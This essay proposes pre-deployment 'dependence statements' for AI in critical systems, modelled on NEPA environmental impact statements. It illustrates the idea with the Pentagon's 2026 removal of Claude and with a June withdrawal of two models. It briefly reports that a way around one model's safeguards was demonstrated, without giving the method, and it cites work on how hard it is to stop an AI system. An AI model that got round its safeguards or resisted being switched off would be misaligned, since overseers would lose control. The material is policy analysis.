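# Pre-deployment assessments of how hard an AI dependency would be to reverse

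## What would a dependence statement be, and what is it modelled on?

A dependence statement is a proposed document that the operator of a critical system would have to file before building artificial intelligence (AI) into it. Critical systems, such as electricity grids, water utilities, hospitals, payment networks and military networks, are those whose failure would quickly harm many people. The operator would describe how much the service will come to rely on the AI and what it would take to stop using it later. The statement is modelled on environmental impact assessment (EIA), the practice of studying a project's environmental effects before approving it. The United States made such studies compulsory for its federal agencies in 1970, and most countries now have some version of them.

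### What the operator would file

Suppose a hospital group plans to let an AI system assign beds and order the emergency queue, work that twelve coordinators now do with an old scheduling program. Before the AI goes live, the group would file a statement with its regulator listing the decisions the AI will take over, the number of coordinators it expects to keep, and its plans for the old program. A reader could use the statement to work out the *fallback capacity*, the share of the service that people or simpler systems could deliver if the group switched the AI off immediately. If four coordinators stay and can handle a third of a normal day's patients, the fallback capacity is about one third. The group would also have to estimate the *reversal cost*, meaning everything it would lose or spend in removing the AI. This includes the price of a replacement, which is easy to estimate, as well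 as the months needed to recruit and train eight new coordinators and the slower care patients would get until they are ready.

The operator is best placed to write the dependence statement, because the maker of the AI model does not know how many coordinators the hospital has or whether anyone still maintains the old program. Unfortunately, the operator also has the most to gain from a low estimate of how hard the dependency would be to reverse.

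Other versions of the idea impose different duties. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025), a report funded by Germany's research ministry, calls for standardised assessments of life-cycle and systemic risk before model releases, large-scale deployments and major expansions of infrastructure. The report focuses on environmental harm and would add a proportionality test that weighs social benefits against environmental harm and injustice. A regulator applying that test could refuse a deployment, whereas a dependence statement alone would let the operator go ahead whatever the figures showed. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) proposes that each financial firm keep an internal register of its AI dependencies, sorted by how critical each one is and how easily the firm could carry on without it. This proposal builds on resilience rules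 that British and European financial regulators already enforce.

### Switching off, replacing, doing without

People who call an AI system "reversible" can mean that someone can switch it off, that another AI system could replace it (*substitution*), or that the service could run without AI. One of Shelby's worked examples shows that a system can be reversible in one of these senses but not another. A firm replaces its fixed rules for screening payments with a machine-learning model. An engineer can presumably disconnect the model in minutes. If the firm connected the model to its own systems through a common software interface, it may be able to switch to another supplier's model without rebuilding much. But if it has scrapped the old rules and kept no other non-AI method, it cannot screen payments without AI.

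Being able to switch a system off is weak evidence of control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that an organisation can have the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still find it very hard to stop because it has no workable alternative. The paper also distinguishes stopping a component from stopping the process around it, because several copies of a model may be running in different organisations, and people or other software may already have acted on its outputs.

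Being able to substitute another model protects an operator against a bankrupt supplier or a steep price rise. It does much less against a flaw that all the leading models share, or a legal order to stop using AI for some task. Shelby's scheme is a little too coarse to capture this difference. It has three classes: *substitutable* dependencies, where the firm could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort; *degradable* ones, where it could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method; and *irreducible* ones, where it could do neither. For critical services, Shelby puts the first two classes in the same tier, so a bank that can change models but has no staff left to do the work would be grouped with a bank that has a full call centre. A dependence statement would have to report separately whether an operator can switch models and whether it can fall back on a reduced or non-AI method.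 The distinction also matters when interpreting real removals, including the Pentagon's removal of Anthropic's model Claude.

A claim that people could take over again needs checking too. Shelby writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". Human staff count as a fallback only if they are still employed, can still do the work without the AI, and practise often enough to stay competent. Shelby calls the fallback "fictional" where the firm has let the manual process wither. This can happen slowly. In another of the examples, a firm uses an AI assistant to answer customers but keeps a contact centre large enough to take all the calls. Managers are then always tempted to shrink the contact centre. The firm could become dependent without anyone deciding that it should, and a statement filed at the start would be out of date within a few budget rounds.

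### Why dependence is a policy problem

The case for a public duty to estimate the cost of reversal is that others bear part of it. Patients and customers suffer the outage, and where many operators buy from the same few AI companies, each adds to a shared exposure that, as Shelby observes, none of them can see from its own position. An operator that bore the whole cost would have good reason to estimate it without a rule. Dependence is not a fault in itself; hospitals, for example, depend on electricity and keep generators, but no one makes them estimate the cost of giving it up.

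In *Load-Bearing*, a December 2026 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky argue that the United States has a limited period in which to make AI in its infrastructure resilient. They say their remedies have to come now, before the spread of AI through these systems makes it "difficult and prohibitively costly to reverse course". They expect AI gradually to displace human workers, which increases reliance on it and removes the people who could have stepped in. Their precedent is the utilities that began connecting their systems to the internet in the 1990s and have struggled with cyber threats ever since. That history is good evidence that adding protection afterwards is hard, but less clear evidence about reversal costs, since few utilities wanted to disconnect.

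*The enrichment paradox* (2026), a theoretical model of people delegating work to AI, predicts that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of AI-free practice to recover its skills. In one setting of the model, requiring people to do a fifth of tasks without AI preserves 92% more capability than the baseline. Recovery takes so long because the model multiplies the rate of relearning by the skill that remains, so people with almost no skill relearn almost nothing. This mechanism is plausible, but real organisations can hire from abroad, reopen training schools and read old manuals, so I would not put the model's recovery time in a dependence statement.

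David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the timing argument in 1980 in *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people could control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so, and that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

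The dilemma supports early action, but it also counts against the proposal, because an operator would be writing its statement when it knows least. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, offers a partial answer. A new technology can do harm through familiar mechanisms, and regulators have had most of their successes in such cases. They did not need to understand a new engine fully to know what its exhaust would do. AI as a whole fits the article's description of the hard cases, which include diffuse and weakly defined capabilities, but dependence on AI may be an easier case. A hospital adopting a bed-allocation model knows how many coordinators it plans to dismiss, even though nobody can predict all the ways the model might fail.

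Genus and Stirling list several of Collingridge's remedies, including keeping options open, managing entrenchment, and choosing technologies whose errors people can correct later, a quality he called *corrigibility*. None of these requires a forecast of the harm. A dependence statement would likewise be an estimate of how correctable a decision is, whatever turns out to be wrong with it.

### The American model

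The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, was the first national law to require environmental impact assessments. *NEPA — Reform in Government Decisionmaking* (1972), an early account by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that the act created, traces the requirement to distrust of official assurances. In early 1969 an offshore well in the Santa Barbara Channel blew out, after the government had said it had considered the environment and taken precautions against spills. Witnesses before Congress wanted an "action-forcing" mechanism to make agencies act on the new policy. Congress responded by requiring a "detailed statement", now known as the environmental impact statement (EIS), for every major federal action that significantly affects the environment.

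The U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare* lists five required contents. The left column below paraphrases them as they have stood since Congress amended the act in 2023. The right column adapts them to AI and has no legal standing.

| Required in an EIS | Possible counterpart in a dependence statement |
|---|---|
| Reasonably foreseeable environmental effects | What the AI will do in the service, and who will rely on it |
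| Foreseeable adverse effects that the agency cannot avoid if it goes ahead | Skills, jobs and equipment the operator will lose even if the AI works well |
| A reasonable range of feasible alternatives, including no action | A smaller deployment, AI alongside existing staff, or no AI |
| The relationship between short-term uses of the environment and its long-term productivity | Savings now, set against the ability to run the service later |
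| Irreversible and irretrievable commitments of federal resources | Reversal cost, and losses that no budget could make good |

The dependence statement is modelled most closely on the last item. Agencies commonly call a commitment *irreversible* when nobody can undo it, as with mined ore or an extinct species. They call it *irretrievable* when people lose the use of something for a period, as with timber they cannot harvest while a road occupies the land. For an AI system, the loss of retired operators' knowledge might be irreversible, and the loss of service quality during a changeover might be irretrievable.

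The 2023 amendment also inserted "Federal" before "resources". On a plain reading, this lets an agency leave out any non-federal resources that a project uses up. A dependence rule with the same limit would cover the hospital's budget but not delays for patients.

### From screening to decision

The process begins with *screening*, in which the agency decides how much study an action needs. Kinds of action that normally have no significant effect fall under a "categorical exclusion" and need no study. If the agency is unsure, it writes an *environmental assessment* (not to be confused with environmental impact assessment, the whole practice), which the Council long recommended keeping to 10 or 15 pages. The agency then either issues a finding of no significant impact, which ends the review, or goes on to a full EIS.

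For a full EIS, the agency next carries out *scoping*, in which it announces its plans and decides, with other agencies and the public, which effects and alternatives to study. It then publishes a *draft* and opens it to *public comment* for at least 45 days, as the Council's regulations require. The agency answers the comments in a *final statement*. Finally, the responsible official states the choice, the alternatives and the reasons in a *record of decision*.

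Much of this sequence came from regulations that the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 and has since repealed. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) made the repeal final in January 2026, after the Council concluded that it has no authority to bind other agencies. The law firm Pillsbury describes each agency's own procedures as the main working framework now. The act still requires an agency to consult others with relevant expertise and to make the statement public, but agencies have more freedom over the steps in between.

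The Council's remaining guidance is not binding, but one part would matter a good deal for AI. According to *CEQ Released New Guidance on NEPA Reviews*, a tracker entry from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, the Council told agencies in September 2025 that they need consider only the "proposed action at hand", and not the effects of projects separate in time or place. Dependence often builds up across projects. In Shelby's example, a firm uses one outside model for its customer assistant, office tools and document checks. No single use may be critical, but the firm would lose all of them together if it lost the model. Separate statements on each use would not show this combined loss.

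### A duty to study, not to refrain

NEPA imposes a *procedural duty*. The agency must study and disclose the effects, but may then go ahead anyway. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), writing that the act prohibits "uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action". The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in a national forest in Washington State. Opponents objected that its EIS contained no complete plan for reducing the harm, including harm to a herd of mule deer. The Court held that NEPA required the Service to discuss such measures but not to produce a finished plan. Provided it had followed the procedure, the Service could lawfully have chosen the resort even if the entire herd would be lost.

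Congress had already written a stronger rule than NEPA's in a 1966 transport law, which the Council's 1972 account lists among NEPA's precursors. Under that law, the Secretary of Transportation may approve a project that encroaches on a public park only if there is no "feasible and prudent alternative". An equivalent rule for AI would forbid a hospital to retire its manual system if it could reasonably keep it. The proposed dependence statement follows NEPA and contains no such prohibition.

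Other countries adopted similar studies and often tied them more closely to project approval. Australia passed a federal law in 1974, and the European Community adopted a directive in 1985. Under the European rules, authorities may not approve a listed project until the assessment is complete, and they must take its results into account. The developer writes the report and the authority examines it, whereas in the United States a federal agency is responsible for the EIS even when a private company wants the permit. A dependence statement would be closer to the European model in this respect, because the operator would write it. Private banks and hospitals often need no federal decision of the kind that triggers NEPA, so lawmakers would have to attach the duty to something else, such as an operating licence.

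Enforcement abroad has varied widely. For years, a Chinese developer who built without an assessment was only ordered to produce one afterwards, and the fine for ignoring the order was at most about $25,000. A bank could avoid the requirement in much the same way if it were allowed to file its dependence statement after scrapping its old software.

### Four tests

The long record of these laws allows four tests of the proposal, one of which is whether statements change decisions. The Council's 1972 account lists projects that officials altered or dropped. For example, after a detailed study, they moved a stretch of Interstate 75 in Georgia to spare Allatoona Lake. Such a list cannot show how many of the changes would have happened anyway. *Social Control of Technological Risks* is more pessimistic, arguing that impact assessment has rarely achieved its aim of informing decisions in advance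 and has often become mere procedure.

The test for *boilerplate*, standard text reused from one document to the next, concerns that decline. If a hospital's account of its dependence would serve equally well for a bank, the hospital's regulator learns nothing from it. Both effects of *litigation* need to be weighed. Private lawsuits delay projects, but they are also the main means of enforcing NEPA and therefore the reason agencies take the statements seriously.

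The remaining test, quantification, is whether officials have managed to put credible numbers on what cannot be undone. The AI proposal is more demanding on this point than its model, NEPA, which requires an agency to describe its irreversible commitments but not to price them. An operator filing a dependence statement would have to give a reversal cost.

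## What happened when AI already in use had to be removed?

In 2026 the United States government twice forced AI models out of service that people were already using. The Department of Defense spent about seven months removing Claude, Anthropic's family of models. In June an export-control order led Anthropic to withdraw two of its most capable models from all customers at once. The Department of Defense case is the better test of whether anyone can estimate in advance how hard a reversal will be, because officials and contractors publicly forecast how long the removal would take.

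### How the Pentagon came to rely on one model

In late 2024 Anthropic, working with the software company Palantir, became the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for classified networks, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*. Palantir's Maven Smart System gives the military intelligence analysis and helps it target weapons. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a $200 million contract and gave similar ones to OpenAI, Google and xAI.

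The Pentagon had contracts with four suppliers. Defense One's *It would take the Pentagon months to replace Anthropic’s AI tools* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Claude was still the only frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) on the Pentagon's classified networks. A defence official said this was because Claude was the easiest model to install on Amazon's cloud, which provides the largest part of the military's shared cloud service. The other three companies worked mainly with other clouds. A dependence statement that only listed contracts would not have shown that the classified networks had a frontier model from just one supplier.

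The military's dependence on Claude was little more than a year old and, in one sense, shallow. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher and former Pentagon official, told Scientific American that the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an agent that acts on its own. It sat on top of existing software and had no connection to weapons. It should have been easier to remove than a model that had run a service for ten years.

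### A deadline that moved

The Pentagon insisted on access to Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that on 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered the federal government to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was labelling the company a supply-chain risk. The government usually reserves that label for companies from hostile countries, such as the Chinese equipment maker Huawei. The military had six months to phase Claude out and kept using it in the meantime, including in the war with Iran.

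According to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*, the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, issued a memo on 6 March giving commanders 180 days to remove the technology. That moved the deadline from 27 August, six months after the order, to 2 September. Breaking Defense (2026) later obtained an almost identical memo, dated 2 April, that restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

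Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) reported that the March memo also offered exemptions for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists". A unit that wanted an exemption had to submit a plan for managing the risk. In effect, it would have had to explain why it could not do without Claude. Writing a dependence statement would have meant considering this before it started using Claude.

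### Forecasts from minutes to 18 months

Before the order, one official conceded that replacing Claude would be massively disruptive, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). People familiar with the dispute told Defense One that it could take three months or longer before the military again had such a powerful tool on its classified networks, and twelve months or longer to replace the capability.

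More estimates followed in March. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reported that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said it would take more than a month just to start the transition in operations against Iran. Joe Saunders, head of the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in a story carried by Air Force Times that certification could take 12 to 18 months when a new system replaces an existing one. But a source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was "simple to swap out the models", and the magazine estimated that the swap itself would take minutes.

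The six months was a deadline the government ordered, and it was very unlikely to be based on a full count of what needed replacing. In the week of the order, the Pentagon was reportedly still asking its commands how much they used Claude.

### The outcome

In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements across its classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). The percentage is hard to interpret because it could refer to systems, users or tasks.

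The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude and Anthropic's other products. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news story, relays the BBC's account and puts the delay at about two months from the planned end of August. But the dates give a delay of a little over five weeks, or less than one week from the revised deadline of 29 September.

Accounts of what caused the delay are hard to reconcile. Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved "months ago". According to 정, the BBC attributed the delay to Claude's presence in many systems and named Maven as one place where the military used it. Both could be right if Maven moved by midsummer and many smaller systems took longer. That would be surprising, because in March Maven looked like the hardest part of the job. Michael also had a reason to describe the exit as smooth, because he had led the failed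 negotiations.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on television on 11 October that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no operational impact. Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*, reported him as saying that the department now uses models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, and that people building applications choose among them. Sankar added that the ability to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth, so the company had a commercial interest in the switch appearing painless.

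| Forecast | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping the model is simple | A source close to Palantir, in Scientific American | Plausible for the installation alone; ending all use took just over seven months |
| Three months or longer until classified networks have a comparable tool | Sources in Defense One | Consistent with the testing still under way in June |
| Six months to end all use | President Trump's order | Missed by about five weeks |
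| Twelve months or longer to replace the capability | Sources in Defense One | Too long, if Michael and Sankar are right about the replacements |
| 12 to 18 months to certify a replacement system | Saunders, in Air Force Times | Too long for the removal as a whole |

The forecasts differ so widely partly because they are for different outcomes: installing a model, having a good one available, or restoring everything people used to do with the old one. A dependence statement that gave a single number of months would need to specify which outcome it meant. The forecast of "three months or even longer" also has no upper limit, so a late finish could not have proved it wrong.

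Saunders may have described the usual pace of certification accurately, but an order from the president and the defense secretary can give a job priority, and the Pentagon had started bringing in other suppliers before the deadline period began. xAI, for example, had already signed a deal for classified work. The replacements also improved during the removal. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and nobody writing an estimate in February could have tested those versions. An operator leaving one AI supplier in a fast-moving market may therefore find substitutes easier to get than it expected. Better substitutes would not help an operator that had to return to work without AI.

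### Why it took seven months

Any replacement for Claude on a classified system first had to pass security reviews. Kahn called software changes inside the Pentagon "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office takes months. Defense One's sources said operators would also have to reconfigure the data they fed into the model, check that the new model did what the military expected, and work out again how to share data in real time with the intelligence agencies, which used Claude widely too.

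Claude itself was easier to replace than what people had built with it. Two people told Reuters that Maven relied on prompts and workflows (series of automated tasks) that developers had made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of its software. Other developers stood to lose the agents they had created to sift through large amounts of data. The work needed to switch grows with use, and it was still growing after the order. A Pentagon technologist said some staff were putting off the change because they were busy creating new workflows in Claude. An estimate of that work made in July 2025, when Anthropic won its contract, would have been far too low by the following March unless someone had updated it.

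Users also had to unlearn habits. People who have worked with a model for months know which prompts it handles badly and which answers need a second look. Kahn, who studies excessive trust in machines, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's mistakes while the new model made different ones. She thought the risk would be slightly higher early on. Scientific American reported that the heaviest users were the most exposed because they had built the most customised ways of working.

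Some people delayed on purpose. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to go slowly, betting that Anthropic and the government would settle before the deadline. Contractors debated whether to move fully to a rival or to remove Anthropic's models in a way that would let them return quickly. These were reasonable bets, because some government leaders privately wanted the models for warfare and cyber defence, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), and the courts kept the outcome open for months. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of two parallel designations of Anthropic as a risk. An appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September, four days before the final deadline, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

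The seven months therefore reflect both technical difficulty and reluctance, and no public account cleanly separates the two. Parts of the military moved much faster. Rozouvan and Barton reported in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part of Maven* that by 20 March a Marine Corps colonel was saying the Corps would not use Claude in Maven. An organisation with no hope of a settlement might have finished sooner. But a hospital whose regulator doubted its AI supplier would probably also have people who preferred the tool being removed and hoped the order would be withdrawn, so a realistic forecast has to allow for them.

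### What the Pentagon knew about its own dependence

Michael has described how the department's leaders discovered the problem. After American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in January 2026, Anthropic asked Palantir whether the military had used its AI in the raid. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael took it as a sign that the company might cut off access, and he went to Hegseth. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) reports that Michael, speaking on a podcast, called it a "whoa moment for the whole leadership" because they saw how much they depended on one company without an alternative.

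The department began asking its contractors how much they relied on Anthropic only when it was preparing to act. It approached Boeing and Lockheed Martin on 25 February, two days before the order, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and planned to approach the other large weapons makers next. Boeing's defence division said it had no active contracts with Anthropic. Lockheed later said it expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single supplier of language models (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’*). Lockheed had every reason to reassure its main customer, but an auditor could at least check its explanation. After designating Anthropic a supply chain risk, the department ordered contractors more generally to report their reliance on its products and start phasing them out.

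Much of the missing information required no forecasting. Anyone with access could have seen that the classified networks had only one frontier model. Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic. Once the leaders understood this, Michael contacted OpenAI, the Pentagon brought in xAI, and Michael said he wanted all the suppliers on the same terms because "I need redundancy".

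This is some evidence that an early dependence statement would have changed a decision, and it is the most encouraging part of the case for the proposal. But it comes from one official, who was a leading participant in the dispute. The prospect of losing the software in the middle of an operation alarmed the Pentagon. The same risk, reported in a routine filing a year earlier when no dispute was expected, might not have alarmed anyone.

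### Two models withdrawn at once

The military had months of warning and kept Claude while it looked for replacements. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts a case in June in which users of Anthropic's newest models had no such period. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It offered Claude Mythos 5, a less restricted version of the same model, only to selected infrastructure companies and cyberdefense specialists. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. According to the headline of an Axios article Perez cites, the company had 90 minutes to comply.

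The government was reacting to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models had comparable abilities. It then trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the method. Access returned in stages, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

The episode is poor evidence of how hard it is to reverse a long dependence. Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for most organisations to rebuild a service around a model or dismiss the staff it replaces. Most customers could presumably go back to what they had used the week before. Some Mythos 5 users may have been worse off, if they had already started using it to find flaws that weaker models could not.

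The case is evidence of how little notice operators can get before they lose access to a model. An order aimed at foreign users also cut off American ones, for a reason unrelated to how they were using the model. A good six-month plan for changing suppliers would not have helped an operator that afternoon. Fallback capacity would have, and a dependence statement needs to report it separately from the time and money that a complete removal would take.

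### Replacing AI with AI

Both removals involved Anthropic, and the government ordered both while the models were still working. Neither shows what happens when an operator has to remove a model because it has failed, perhaps through a flaw that rival models share. Such cases may accumulate slowly. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, which two language models had coded, and found no stop in roughly 80% of them.

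The Pentagon also had willing substitutes. OpenAI announced a deal for classified work within hours of the order against Anthropic. This was substitution, as defined in the previous section, so the seven months are an estimate of how long substitution takes in a large, security-conscious organisation whose supplier keeps the old model running until the end. They may be a poor guide to how long it would take to return to working without AI, particularly once staff have lost the necessary skills. The closest thing to evidence on that question is a remark by one official, who told Reuters that staff were in some cases using tools such as Microsoft Excel to search large datasets by hand, work they had previously given to Claude. The official called the shift wasteful.

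The cost of removal is even less clear than the time required. Saunders called the cost of replacing the models "substantial" and mentioned lost productivity, but the Reuters story gives no total. The published figures measure other things. The $200 million was the value of Anthropic's contract, and the more than $1 billion that Reuters reports for Palantir is the potential value of its Maven-related contracts. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but that is the supplier's loss. The Pentagon's own cost would include Palantir's rebuilding work, the security reviews, the abandoned agents and the hours staff spent on spreadsheets. Those costs fall on different budgets, and some appear on none, so the department could have trouble adding them up even now.

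## Do required environmental statements change decisions?

Emil Michael's account of the Pentagon describes one case in which officials learned how dependent they were and then changed course. Environmental impact assessment provides thousands of cases in which a law required officials to study a project's environmental effects before deciding. Studies of these cases mostly find that the resulting statements often change a project's details but rarely stop it. Their findings differ more on how much of the change the statements caused.

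### The project nobody sees

Researchers can't observe what an agency would have built without a statement, so they can't directly measure what the statement achieved. An agency that drops a road after studying it may already have been losing interest. A company may decide not to propose a refinery beside a marsh because it expects the study to go badly, and that decision leaves no record. NEPA also took effect for all federal agencies at once, so researchers have no group of exempt agencies to compare them with.

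*Toward NEPA performance* (Emerson, Baldwin and colleagues, 2022) sorts the existing research by what it examines. Some researchers ask practitioners whether assessment works, and practitioners consistently find it valuable. Others grade the documents, for example on how thoroughly they cover climate change, but the grades don't show whether anybody acted on the documents. Only some studies look for effects on decisions. Most of the research either relies on experts' perceptions or examines at most a dozen or two of the thousands of statements that American agencies have written since the 1970s.

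The Council on Environmental Quality's official review of NEPA's first 25 years, *The National Environmental Policy Act* (1997), also rests on opinion. The Council gathered views from 11 groups, including federal agencies, businesses, academics and citizens. It called NEPA a success but admitted that agencies had spent millions of dollars and years of work on documents with little effect on decisions. The admission is stronger evidence than the praise because the Council oversees NEPA.

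Two American studies that did examine decisions reached opposite conclusions. Ginger and Mohai (1993) analysed several hundred EISs on proposed wilderness areas and found that the process had a limited effect. Ruple and Capone (2016), in *NEPA—Substantive Effectiveness Under a Procedural Mandate*, examined 16 EISs for oil and gas fields in the Mountain West and found that the final decisions would do substantially less environmental harm than the companies' original proposals. Emerson and colleagues suggest that one reason for the difference is that Congress makes the final decision on wilderness areas, whereas the agency responsible for an oil and gas EIS also decides on the project. Decision-makers may take more notice of their own studies.

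A weakness of the oil and gas result is that Ruple and Capone measured the reduction from the original proposal, and a company that expects to be bargained down has a reason to propose too many wells. They accept that other laws, such as the Clean Air Act, may explain part of the reduction, but conclude that outside factors cannot explain all of it.

### Small changes are common and refusals are rare

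Wood and Jones (1997) studied 40 British decisions on planning consent. They interviewed planning officers, developers and consultants, and asked the officers whether the decisions would have been different without environmental impact assessment (EIA). *The interminable issue of effectiveness* (Cashmore, Gwilliam and colleagues, 2004), a review of research from several countries, reports the results. More than a third of the planning officers said EIA had a substantial or considerable influence on their recommendations, but in only one case (3%) did an officer think the decision would have gone the other way without it. In 47% of cases the officers thought EIA had made no difference to the decision. In the rest they thought the decision would have been the same but saw other benefits, such as information they could use to set conditions.

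The gap between those answers is a reason to be cautious about surveys in general, because an official can easily agree that a document was influential but has to think harder to say what would have happened without it. Wood and Jones also found that where people credited EIA with more than a marginal influence, the decision-makers' own summary reports did not reflect that influence.

The answer depends on what counts as a change. Authorities can refuse a project, or the developer can cancel it. The developer can also change the design, for instance by moving a road or building a smaller plant, or leave the project much as it was and add *mitigation*, meaning measures that reduce the harm, such as a fish ladder beside a dam. *EIA as Regulation* (Christensen, Kørnøv and Nielsen, 2005) gives figures on design changes in Danish projects, separating those developers made before they applied from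 those they made during the assessment. For the United States, *Quantifying the substantive influence of public comment* (Stava, Thogmartin and colleagues, 2025) counts what agencies changed in just over a hundred environmental impact statements.

| Kind of change | How often it happens |
|---|---|
| Refusing the project | Of 14 jurisdictions in an international survey, six reported no refusals and eight reported refusing 1–20% of projects (Cashmore and colleagues) |
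| Choosing a different main alternative | 21 of 104 American EISs (Stava and colleagues) |
| Changing the design | 68% of projects in Wood and Jones's British study and 52% in a Dutch study (both in Cashmore and colleagues); over 90% of Danish cases during the assessment, mostly in minor ways (Christensen and colleagues) |
| Changing the mitigation plan | 45 of 108 American EISs (Stava and colleagues) |

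The refusals in the first row are an upper limit on the number caused by assessment, because authorities also refuse projects for reasons unrelated to the environment. The design figures are hard to compare across countries because researchers may disagree on how large a change must be to count as a modification. Cashmore and colleagues conclude that assessment mostly fine-tunes projects and rarely affects basic decisions such as where to build.

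A 1996 international survey by Sadler, also in the review, collected 324 questionnaires, mainly from people who work in impact assessment. About 70% said EIA always or often contributes to better-informed decisions. Only 18% said it always or often avoids irreversible changes, and 29% said it seldom or never does. These are the opinions of people with a professional interest in EIA, which makes the 18% figure more striking.

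Small changes to a plan could still matter more for AI than for a dam. A slightly smaller dam floods most of the same valley, but a hospital that installs its bed-allocation system as planned can make itself much less dependent on the system by keeping eight coordinators instead of four and maintaining the old scheduling program. A dependence statement could therefore be useful even if it never stopped a deployment.

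### Specialists on the staff

An agency that must study a dam's effect on fish has to hire someone who understands fish. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* explains that these recruits bring different values as well as different skills, so an agency full of civil engineers may gradually come to care more about the environment. Serge Taylor found this kind of change at the Army Corps of Engineers and the Forest Service, the two agencies he studied for *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984). His book mattered partly because the idea's most persistent advocate until then, Lynton Caldwell, had helped to design NEPA.

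A serious system can require hundreds of staff, as Brazil's did. A developer there needs separate environmental licences to plan, build and operate a project. In 2003 Ibama, the federal licensing agency, had three or four permanent licensing analysts and about 100 consultants. A decade later it had 400 to 450 analysts, all of whom had passed qualifying tests, according to Hochstetler (2017), in *Environmental impact assessment*. Licensing practitioners also worked on better procedures. For example, state licensing agencies and the National Environmental Council worked with local communities and the wind industry to write guidelines for faster approval of wind farms that avoided dunes and protected areas. But Hochstetler finds that economic agencies typically win when they fight environmental agencies over a project.

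Specialists also have limited power inside a single agency. Forty years after NEPA became law, Stern and colleagues (2010) found that Forest Service employees still differed in how they understood its purpose. The team members who did most of the daily work on the studies put more emphasis than their colleagues on reducing harm. The line officers, who typically make the decision, put the most emphasis on efficiency and the least on reducing harm.

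### Changing the plan before filing

Developers make many changes before an outsider sees any document. In about half of the Danish cases, they modified their projects before formally applying. In the British study, developers changed 31% of projects only before publishing the statement and 16% only afterwards. Changing a plan is cheapest early on, before anyone has bought land or poured concrete. Some of these developers would have revised their plans anyway, and others had probably learned from experience what the authorities would object to.

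Cashmore and colleagues also cite evidence that a strong assessment system deters people from proposing badly damaging projects. If so, the figures understate the effect, and the best systems may look the least effective because the worst projects never reach them. This also makes the claim very hard to check. Deterrence can stop good projects too. Legal Planet gives the example of agencies that avoid forest management that would reduce fire risk, because the work might require an EIS. A burdensome dependence statement could likewise discourage a hospital from adopting an AI system that would have saved lives.

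### Promising mitigation to avoid the full study

An agency that finds a significant effect while writing its short environmental assessment can add mitigation until the effect no longer counts as significant. It then issues a mitigated finding of no significant impact (*mitigated FONSI*) and skips the EIS.

Agencies use the short route far more often. The Council on Environmental Quality estimated in 1993 that they were preparing about 50,000 environmental assessments a year. Between 1990 and 1995 they produced an average of 508 environmental impact statements a year, counting drafts and supplements separately. Nobody knows how many of the assessments led to mitigation that would not have happened otherwise, but the Council's survey suggested that the number of mitigated findings was growing.

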